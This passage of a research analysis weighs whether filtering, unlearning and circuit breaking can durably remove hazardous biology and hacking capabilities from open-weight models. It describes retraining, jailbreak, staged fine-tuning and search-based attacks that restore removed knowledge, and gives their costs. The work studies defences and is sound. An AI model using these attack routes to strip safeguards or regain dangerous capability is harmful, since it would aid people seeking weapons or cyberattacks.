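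The gap between *t*₁ and *t*₂ could nevertheless be short. If a model becomes dangerous only when it can reason well enough to plan and carry out a whole project, the same reasoning may let it work out what it was never taught. The gap is probably shortest for software, where a model can test its guesses by running code, and longest for secrets and unpublished laboratory results. An open-weight model's weights stay fixed after release, but its users can give it better tools or switch to a more capable model as soon as one is released. The time that removal buys therefore depends on the best model an attacker can get.

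Lee and colleagues, like Roger, expect removal to make dangerous activity easier to detect, because a model has to work out or search for the removed information. This benefit applies mainly to hosted models, and it requires a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of questions. In the example of the device that releases energy quickly, each question could pass as ordinary engineering, and the device's purpose would be clear only from the sequence.

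Like O'Brien, Lee and colleagues expect filtering or unlearning to work for a while and then weaken. The two sides disagree mainly about how reassuring this is. Lee and colleagues regard the delay as a benefit in itself, while O'Brien fears that companies will mistake a temporary safeguard for a permanent one and have no replacement ready when it stops working.

### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about models more capable than those in the early experiments.

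| Observation | If removal is a lasting safeguard | If removal fails with generality | If removal buys time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successively larger models with the same filter | Stay well behind unfiltered models on dangerous tasks | Catch up with unfiltered models | Stay behind for several generations, then catch up |
| Indirect questions that never name the subject | Bring little useful help | Bring nearly full help from general models | Bring help only after long reasoning or searching |
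| A narrow filter that spares neighbouring science | Gives substantial protection | Gives little protection | Protects for a while, longest for isolated knowledge |
| Agents with search tools | Remain much less useful to an attacker than unfiltered agents | Perform about as well as unfiltered agents | Take longer and leave more evidence |

A low score on WMDP would not show which of the three views is right, because all three are consistent with removal stopping a model from answering direct questions about a subject. A better experiment would apply the same filter to increasingly large models and test them on whole tasks, with and without search tools. If the gap between filtered and unfiltered models shrank steadily with size, that would strongly support the sceptics' forecast.

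O'Brien wrote earlier in 2026 that EleutherAI and another research group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how the effect of filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. A commentator in the same discussion estimated that training a model with 6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Cost rises in proportion to both model size and the amount of text, so training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text would cost about $2 million. The experiment also needs at least two models of each size, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

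## How much retraining brings a removed capability back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so removing a dangerous capability from one protects the public only to the extent that restoring the capability takes effort. Researchers usually measure that effort in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights change once.

### Unlearning that a few steps reversed

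The early evidence mostly concerned unlearning in finished models and was discouraging. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied their retraining test to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. For each set of facts, they made the model unlearn all 785, retrained it on 628 and asked about the other 157. With every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities nearly intact, its score on facts from pretraining was at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining. They also suspect that some tests overstate how well unlearning works because researchers first teach the model invented facts and then make it forget them.

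Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retrained an unlearned model on ten passages from the retain set, which contains none of the hazardous material and so could not reteach the subject. The model had scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards, and the retraining brought its score back to 61.6%. The same retraining raised the score of a copy that had learned to refuse from 27.9% to 57.0%, so unlearning gave no more protection against this attack than refusal training did.

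Several unlearning methods shared this weakness. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of unlearning hazardous biology and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo them. After the most successful tampering attack on each, seven of the eight models scored between 57% and 71%, against 70% for the original model. The eighth, which used TAR, stayed at 36% but could barely write fluent text.

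TAR's developers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining, but this claim was based only on the attacks they tried. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran some of those attacks with the original code and changed only the random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. This was enough to make the defence fail. An attacker can repeat an attack until one run works, so a defence that holds on average may still offer little security.

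Newer defences have the same problem. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past recent safeguards against fine-tuning without fine-tuning the model. Well-known jailbreaks raised the share of successful attacks from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. The safeguards' designers assumed that an attacker would have to teach the model something, but the model had already learned much of it in pretraining.

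### Why fresh weights help

The experiment with English and Korean text by Lee and colleagues suggests why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Even after the bilingual model had learned to copy the English-only one, it recovered Korean much faster at every learning rate they tried. (The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each step.)

Many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. The bilingual model already had circuits for Korean, and training probably disconnected them without removing them, because this was enough to change the outputs. A little Korean text could then reconnect them. A model that starts from random weights has no Korean circuits. It learns only what it needs to copy its teacher, so if the teacher's outputs show no Korean, training does little to create those circuits.

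The teacher in that experiment had never seen Korean, but a developer with a finished model can only copy an unlearned version of it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three unlearning methods to models that knew the unwanted subject, then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized one. The new models relearned the subject much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

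How well the student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic version, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, one method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and that teacher's student resisted relearning less well.

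Full distillation costs as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, the variant that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. They calculate the damaged weights as

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(unlearned) + *αβN*,

where *θ* stands for the weights and *N* for random noise. When *α* is 0, nothing changes. When *α* and *β* are both 1, the old weights disappear and the method becomes distillation from scratch. Values in between keep part of the old model.

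For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the computing power spent on repair, and even a damage level of *α* = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, *α* had to reach about 0.55 before resistance improved meaningfully. A developer may therefore have to find the right amount of damage separately for each subject.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing power needed for retraining, and Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. For a large model, 60% of a pretraining run would still be very expensive.

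These results come from very small models and short attacks. Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on a more realistic case, removing hazardous knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. UNDO again slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack. But the model's average score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar balance of robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a longer repair would make a model of this size as robust as the small ones.

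### How the filtering experiment worked

EleutherAI and its partners tested filtering on larger models and with much longer attacks. They trained a series of 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers and more examples of questions and instructions. They repeated some text when training the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

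The filter had two stages. The first was a simple text search for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks, which cleared more than 90% of them. The second stage was a small classifier, trained on 198,184 documents, that scored the rest for hazardous content. EleutherAI set it to delete any document that scored about 1% or higher.

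In a test on labeled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. EleutherAI therefore compared two versions of the filter. The strong version deleted everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later mixture. The weak version filtered the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the later mixture, where it deleted 4.96%.

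Running both filtering stages on all the data took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training a model. But it occupied 80 graphics processors (GPUs) for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is roughly 18% of the GPU time that one training run took, a larger share presumably because the chips were often waiting for data. A developer can reuse the filtered data for later models, so even 18% is modest.

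### What the scores measure

EleutherAI used WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, each with four answer choices. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the answer choices without the questions. The three models had 405 correct answers in common, so answering one of those 405 questions correctly is weak evidence of knowledge.

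EleutherAI removed those 405 questions, leaving 868 that are harder to guess. It also made a second test from 1,076 of the original questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side, so it is much harder to compare them and pick the one that sounds right. Testers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 questions | Options hidden |
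|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

How much the filter removed depends on the test. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models 9 or 10, so filtering removed about half of that margin. With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored almost exactly at chance. Some of their remaining margin on the multiple-choice test may come from general biology knowledge or skill at guessing. When EleutherAI trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 documents of other multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' low scores.

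The filtered models knew little hazardous biology but still scored about 40% on the full test, because some answers are easy to guess. The unlearned models in the comparison by Che and colleagues scored only 24% to 32%, and a model that simply lacked the knowledge should have done better. The unlearned models' low scores suggest that unlearning had disrupted their answers to biology questions in general, which would also explain why a little training restored their performance. The two experiments used different models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

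Even the improved tests do not measure whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge, because EleutherAI had trained it only until it passed 50% on the full test. The experiment therefore reveals little about filtering a model with expert knowledge.

### Ten thousand steps

To attack the models, EleutherAI fine-tuned them on the 24,453 papers on hazardous biology assembled for WMDP. Each run covered the papers twice, a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs trained all the weights. The other two used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights.

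Filtering withstood retraining better than any other defence in the experiment. According to EleutherAI's summary, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one afterwards. Earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as many.

The filtered models did worse against an attack that altered their internal activity as they read a question. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden, so EleutherAI suspects it mainly made the models better at guessing. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples, and may have made them slightly harder to retrain.

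EleutherAI also tested one of Roger's suggestions, training the model on false statements about the dangerous subject. A language model rewrote the hazardous papers in two versions, one with errors a layperson would not notice and one close to nonsense. Mixing these papers into the last part of training slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test. On the other tests, it raised the models' scores more often than it lowered them. EleutherAI's explanation is that even false biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. It thinks the idea could still work, but that the false documents would need much more careful design.

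How well filtering works also seems to depend on the kind of capability. Other researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on text without toxic and harmful material. EleutherAI attacked that model with 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests and found it only slightly harder to corrupt than an unfiltered one. It was also easier to corrupt with worked examples in the prompt. EleutherAI hypothesises that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, and fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to obey, which a model can pick up from almost any text. If so, filtering is a reasonable way to limit a model's expertise in virology but a poor way to limit its readiness to help criminals.

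EleutherAI calls its safeguards "tamper-resistant" in its paper's title, which is fair compared with earlier defences, but the results don't show that the lost knowledge cannot come back. The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so nobody knows how many more would have closed the gap. The four main runs also used a single learning rate, and EleutherAI acknowledges that other attacks would probably have worked better. This limited testing is a serious limitation, given the failures that Qi and colleagues found in other defences.

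Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard has withstood, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for the filtered models would specify the 24,453 papers, the 10,000 steps and the learning rate. It would not cover an attacker who had better text or trained for longer.

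Better filtering can raise that rating only so far, because a well-filtered model is already close to one that never learned the subject, which is the standard for complete removal. The model still learns things like English, general science and how to answer questions from the remaining text, so an attacker has to supply only the specialist material. Greater resistance would require making the model slow to learn the subject, as some of the combined methods try to do.

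### What the attack costs

The attack EleutherAI describes took far less computation than training the model. A run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, while training one model took about 15,632 hours on the closely related H100.

- Computing time: 17 × 2 = 34 GPU-hours, and 34 ÷ 15,632 is about 0.2% of the original training.
- Text: 305 million ÷ 550 billion is about 0.06% of the original tokens.
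- Documents: the strong filter deleted 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, or about 34.5 million. The attacker used 24,453.

Assuming a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $100 and the original training about $47,000. Anyone who can afford 100 training steps can almost certainly afford 10,000. EleutherAI makes the same point and describes the resistance it achieved as not very large in absolute terms.

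The cost of retraining on the same amount of text should rise roughly in proportion to the model's size. A model with 100 times as many weights would need about 3,400 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the same rental rate. That would deter a curious individual but not a well-funded group. A larger model might need fewer examples, though, which would lower the cost.

EleutherAI expects an attacker to have more trouble getting the training text than the computing power. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their data and tests. From this, EleutherAI estimates that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and would need help from experts. If it is right, computing power would make up less than 1% of the attacker's costs for a model of this size. The number of training steps would then be a poor measure of resistance, because the steps would account for so little of the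 cost. It would be more useful to measure how much of the capability a model recovers after training on 100 or 1,000 relevant papers, and how much the result depends on who chose them.

The estimate could be too high or too low. WMDP's $200,000 also paid for writing questions, and its papers came from a public database, so an attacker who needs only the papers might spend much less. But WMDP deliberately avoids the most dangerous material, and the text needed to teach a model how to make a real weapon may be secret or may never have been written down. EleutherAI says the relationship between the effort of collecting such text and the effect of training on it is not well understood.

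These figures also apply only to attackers who do the retraining themselves. Once someone with enough skill and money restores the knowledge and publishes the new weights, everyone else can download them. A restored model could spread as widely as the models that users have already stripped of refusals. A group planning an attack might keep its version secret, but hobbyists who object to restrictions would have no reason to.

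### Compared with the other safeguards for open weights

Retraining a model to restore the removed capability costs $100 in computing power and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars in text. That is a small expense for someone seeking a weapon of mass destruction, but it is more than it costs to defeat any other safeguard built into an open-weight model.

The safety gap is the difference between how dangerous a model is with its safeguards and how dangerous it is without them. For the refusing model in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, the gap was 29 points. Refusal training doesn't remove knowledge, so the gap should widen as models grow and know more. Filtering training data lowers the score a model gets once its safeguards are removed.

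By the rule for counting contributions, filtering therefore adds a good deal of safety to an open-weight model that otherwise relies on refusals. An attacker who could have retrained the model with ten examples of almost anything now needs thousands of relevant papers. This would stop people who remove a model's refusals for fun and then stumble on something dangerous, and it would slow a novice who does not know which papers matter. It would do much less against a trained biologist, who can choose the papers and may not need the model's knowledge.

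Few developers publish enough for outsiders to judge how large the gap is in their models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly assess what their models can do after users strip the safeguards. It also notes that Meta generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. OpenAI, by contrast, attacked its gpt-oss models by fine-tuning them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). According to EleutherAI, the company described extensive attacks but did not give the number of examples or steps, so its effort cannot be compared with the 10,000 steps of the filtering experiment. EleutherAI also counts OpenAI among the developers that report filtering without describing it precisely.

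### The rival model an attacker can download instead

An attacker can skip restoring the filtered model if another available model already has the knowledge. EleutherAI tested several popular open-weight models of similar size on the same questions. On the 868 harder ones, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%, the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 7B scored 58.3%, and EleutherAI's own unfiltered model scored 43.2%. Someone who spent weeks retraining a filtered model to reach 43.2% again would have a worse source of hazardous biology than one they could have downloaded for free. EleutherAI built its models for research, not to compete, but the comparison applies to any filtered model with unfiltered alternatives.

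An attacker will normally choose the cheaper way of getting what they want, so

obstacle created by filtering = the smaller of (cost of restoring the filtered model, cost of using an unfiltered rival).

Instead of retraining a filtered model, an attacker can use an unfiltered one, though it may be less capable. If an equally good unfiltered model is available, filtering is almost no obstacle, however well it resists retraining. Filtering hinders attackers most when the filtered model is much better than every unfiltered one.

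That lead may not last long. In 2025, EleutherAI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind hosted ones. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tampering with open-weight models, puts the best of them only several months behind. It also notes that leading developers of hosted models have recently warned that their systems may be crossing thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If these estimates are right and open-weight developers do not filter, an unfiltered model that anyone can download would reach a given threshold within about a year of the first hosted model. A filtered open-weight model released in the meantime would protect the public until then at most.

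These estimates describe general ability, and an open-weight model could lag further behind in biology if its developer had filtered the training data well. Developers publish too little about their filters to show which of the leading models are unfiltered, but an attacker can find out by asking the models biology questions.

Unfiltered rival models could also make it easier to restore the capability removed from a filtered one. EleutherAI expects attackers to have the most difficulty finding good training text, and an unfiltered model could help them choose papers or understand them. A company that filters the strongest open-weight model can still create a real obstacle for some months, but the next company to take the lead would also have to filter its model to keep that obstacle in place.

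## Whether a capable model can do without the removed knowledge

An attacker does not need to retrain removed knowledge into a model's weights if the model performs well enough without it, and sceptics expect this to happen more often as models improve. The attacker can paste documents into the model's context (the text it works from while answering) or give it a search tool to find them. The model may be able to work out what it lacks from what it still knows. It may also learn the missing skill in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its weights change to favour whatever led to success.

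A model can use documents, search or reasoning to make up for removed knowledge without any change to its weights, so even perfect removal cannot rule this out. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, usually before release, so a developer can accidentally restore a removed capability while training the model in another skill.

### Documents in the context

EleutherAI built a test for the simplest case by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on hazardous biology. Experts were supposed to know the answers from memory, while non-experts were supposed to find the questions hard on their own and trivial after reading the abstract. EleutherAI gave each model the questions both "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

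Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject but not their ability to read about it.

It is less clear how much this would help an attacker, because a non-expert with the abstract could have answered too. The test does not show whether a filtered model could combine fifty papers into a working plan, or notice that a published method leaves out a step. Both are easier with familiarity with the field, much of which filtering removes. But EleutherAI's models were small and were not trained to follow instructions or use tools. A current agent would probably make much better use of the same documents, which is why O'Brien no longer dismisses this route.

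Current models can also read far more text at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a context of one million tokens for the company's newest model. The papers that EleutherAI used for retraining average about 6,200 tokens each, so roughly 160 of them would fit. An attacker who knows which papers matter might be able to put them in the context instead of retraining the model. A filtered model has little background for choosing papers, so an attacker who doesn't know which ones matter gets less help.

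EleutherAI points out that the same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. The developer could keep dual-use material out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and connect the model to it only for trusted users. This doesn't work for open weights, because anyone can connect the model to any database.

### Circuit breaking as a second layer

Circuit breaking reduces the problem because it changes how a model processes a subject, whether the material comes from the weights or from the prompt. EleutherAI's version adds small sets of weights at six of the model's layers and trains them to keep the internal activity there close to the original on harmless text. On hazardous text, training pushes the activity towards a right angle to the original (a dot product of zero), so that later layers receive little of the original information.

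Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity as it reads hazardous text, including an abstract about a dangerous virus. When EleutherAI added circuit breaking to its filtered models, the models resisted answering the biology questions correctly even with the answer in the prompt. A second version, which added latent adversarial training, gave the same protection. In this method, the trainer disturbs the model's internal activity in ways meant to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to withstand the disturbances.

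In EleutherAI's experiment, filtering evidently did not weaken circuit breaking, though there was some reason to think it might. Circuit breaking needs the model to tell hazardous text from harmless text. *Position* cites an argument that a model trained without examples of an unwanted subject represents it poorly, and that this makes the subject harder to control later. Perhaps the models in the experiment had already learned enough from ordinary biology to recognise the hazardous material.

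The combination of filtering and circuit breaking failed when EleutherAI fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied what filtering had removed. No defence EleutherAI tested resisted this staged attack. Someone who has the weights can try as many attacks as they like, in any order.

The staged attack may also take much less effort than restoring the knowledge by retraining, where the hardest part is probably getting good training text. Training on encyclopedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking when it was the only defence. If harmless text also works for the first stage of the combined attack, the attacker needs only the papers relevant to the task, not a specialist training set. The filtered models' resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining would then be weak evidence that they are safe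 from someone who has those papers.

### Search tools

In the open-book test, EleutherAI always supplied the right document, but a model with a search tool has to find it. A filtered model may not know what to search for at first, because the strong filter deleted the documents that used the field's technical terms. This disadvantage probably shrinks quickly, since a general query may lead to a review article that contains the terms for the next query.

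OpenAI came closer to testing search directly when it tried to make its open-weight gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train the models on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it trained them in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI also collected specialist data and took the best or most common of several answers from the models.

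The results are hard to interpret as evidence about removal. On OpenAI's internal tests, the tuned models scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that on biology benchmarks they were level with or slightly ahead of the best open-weight models of the time, which came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Since OpenAI reports filtering its training data, supporters of removal can argue that browsing and heavy training failed to raise a filtered model to o3's level, while sceptics can argue that they raised it to the level of its best open rivals. OpenAI would have needed to test an unfiltered gpt-oss with the same additional training to decide between these readings. Both gpt-oss and o3 also date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at long searches.

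### Reasoning from what remains

Reasoning can replace some kinds of removed knowledge better than others, and WMDP tests different kinds. One of its biology questions is about the mutations that appeared consistently when researchers studied airborne transmission of bird flu in mammals. The answer is an experimental result, so a model could at best reason its way to an informed guess. Another question is about the attributes that would make a biological agent effective for terrorists. A model could work out much of that answer, as could a thoughtful person with no training in biology.

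EleutherAI's closed-book results therefore leave open whether a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, could do without some of the removed knowledge. The filtered models scored at chance with the answer options hidden, but the test did not let them reason before answering. A reasoning model might work out the answers that follow from general principles but not those that depend on experimental results.

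*Position* accepts that models can recombine harmless knowledge, but a developer would still need to measure how much a particular model can rebuild. Researchers could divide the test questions into those that follow from general science and those that depend on a particular experiment, then let a filtered reasoning model think for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. If its score rose only on the general science questions, removal would remain useful for the rest, even in much more capable models. If both scores rose, ordinary text would have to contain more traces of the deleted experiments than the developer had supposed.

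### Kimi K3's uneven abilities

Hacking is a harder case for removal, because a model can run code to check its guesses. If general ability brought every specialised ability with it, a model near the frontier in general ability would also be near it in hacking. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, appeared to be a counterexample. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the model scored near Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks.

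Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model starts with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for reaching stages that range from triggering a crash, through reading and writing the program's memory, to running any program on the target (arbitrary code execution).

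The institutes also tested the model in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They compared the model with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026, and with the leading American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
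| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Refusals do not explain K3's low scores, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so they were comparing what the models could do. K3 scored near the frontier on popular benchmarks but could not complete any of the hardest exploits.

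The institutes call the comparison preliminary, and they estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The American figure is an average over models that remain unnamed, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two best American models completed it six and seven times. An average score understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If K3's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, but they show that K3 could carry out such an attack, though not reliably.

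### Why K3 lagged

One explanation for K3's uneven scores would strongly favour removal. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could account for the scores. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about offensive hacking, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. The classifiers would in effect have filtered K3's training data. K3 would then be a large, modern example of a model that learned general skills from a stronger one but did not work out offensive hacking for itself.

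The evidence for this is thin. Kratsios's accusation does not prove that Moonshot copied Fable, and any copying would have been in addition to K3's own pretraining. The Decoder cites as support that the American models displayed their hacking skills only after the institutes disabled their safeguards. That is consistent with the explanation, but the American models would have displayed the same skills wherever K3's training data came from.

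K3 may simply have been behind the frontier. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models trailed it by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and The Decoder notes that K3's results fit this pattern. The Decoder later reported that K3 also lagged in mathematics, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic's classifiers block mathematics. If K3 trailed in two difficult and largely unrelated subjects, the popular benchmarks probably overstated its capabilities.

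If K3 was less general than it appeared, it is a poor test of whether a generally capable model can do without the removed knowledge. The mathematics result makes a general lag the more likely explanation, although a shortage of hacking data could also have contributed. K3 is still evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, that a model with high scores on general benchmarks must have every dangerous skill. It is much weaker evidence about a model that also matches the best models in mathematics.

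### Kimi K3.1 Pro after deliberate removal

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October 2026, came closer to a controlled experiment. Moonshot describes it as a version of K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

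The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, during development, Moonshot found unplanned hacking material in its reinforcement-learning tasks and in its data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more specialised text. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general coding.

Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had none of these risk-reduction measures. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to The Indian Express. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. These scores cannot be compared with K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench, which is a different test.

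How much a fall from 90.5% to 81.0% matters depends on what an attacker needs. The table is based on the assumptions that each score is the chance of success on one attempt and that attempts are independent.

| Measure | Without removal | With removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90.5% | 81.0% | Down by about a tenth |
| Failure on one attempt | 9.5% | 19.0% | Doubled |
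| Odds of success | 9.5 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 | Down by about 55% |
| Five successes in a row | 61% | 35% | Down by about 43% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 99% | 96% | Down by about 3% |

Supporters of removal can point out that the model fails twice as often, which matters most in an attack that needs many steps to work in sequence, especially if one mistake alerts the defender. Sceptics can point out that the model keeps nine in ten of its successes. That matters most when a criminal can scan thousands of systems for a vulnerable one, or copy the target's software and practise on it. Much real hacking allows such retries, but assuming that each attempt is independent exaggerates how much they help, because a model may fail at the same flaw every time.

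The test may also have been too easy to show the full effect. The unrestricted version scored 90.5%, so the test had few difficult tasks on which the two versions could differ. The hardest exploits matter most for Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A test on which the unrestricted version scored 50% would have been more informative.

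The comparison with the predecessor needs similar care. If *x* is the predecessor's score on the same test, the later training would have raised it by 90.5 − *x* points without the restrictions, and removal prevented 9.5 of those points:

share of the gain prevented = 9.5 ÷ (90.5 − *x*).

If the predecessor scored 50%, the 9.5-point drop means that removal prevented about 23% of the gain the new training would have added, but if it scored 75%, removal prevented about 61%.

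All of these numbers come from Moonshot. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, stresses that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, but when Maier wrote on 26 October, nobody outside the company could check its claims.

### Incomplete filtering or rebuilding

A filtered model may keep a dangerous ability because the developer missed some of the relevant data, or because the model rebuilt the ability from harmless material. Better filtering can fix only the first problem, so what the developer should do next depends on the cause.

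Data that Moonshot did not remove probably accounts for a good deal of K3.1 Pro's remaining 81.0%. The press accounts describe filtering in mid-training and reinforcement learning but do not mention pretraining. Maier concludes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3's base presumably learned about software flaws from the web, as other models do. If so, K3.1 Pro never lacked the knowledge, and its score cannot show whether a model could rebuild hacking skill from nothing. In the terms used for other methods, Moonshot limited the capability's growth rather than removing it.

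K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 is better evidence for the sceptics. It became better at hacking even though Moonshot had removed the hacking tasks from its later training. The most natural explanation is that general practice at coding and long tasks also made it better at using what it already knew about software flaws. Sceptics had predicted this kind of transfer. However, some hacking tasks may have slipped past the filter, and Moonshot has an interest in showing improvement over K3.

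In EleutherAI's biology experiment, by contrast, the strong filter deleted nearly twice as much of the final training mixture as the weak one, yet the two models scored within about a point of each other on the questions that were harder to guess. Documents that the filters missed in that mixture therefore do not explain much of what the filtered models could still do.

Once outsiders have K3.1 Pro's weights, they can run only some of the necessary tests. They can compare it with K3, whose weights are already public, on the same hacking tasks. They can stop it from running code or limit how long it reasons, to see how much of its skill depends on working things out. They can also retrain it on a few hacking examples to see how quickly the skill recovers. They cannot repeat Moonshot's main comparison unless the company also publishes the unrestricted version, which would defeat the purpose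 of the restrictions.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. AISI uses narrow tasks to measure particular hacking skills, and simulated networks to measure whether a model can plan and sustain a long attack. Removal should mainly lower scores on the narrow tasks, where a model fails if it lacks the required technique. General reinforcement learning should mainly raise scores in the simulated networks. A single combined score, like Moonshot's, could hide both effects.

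Reinforcement learning is more likely to make up for removed knowledge in hacking than in biology, because it works best when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can do this for an exploit, but growing a virus takes days in a laboratory, and no program can reliably determine whether a model's instructions would work. In biology, the greater risk is that a model will use documents and search, which can supply the results of experiments that others have already done.

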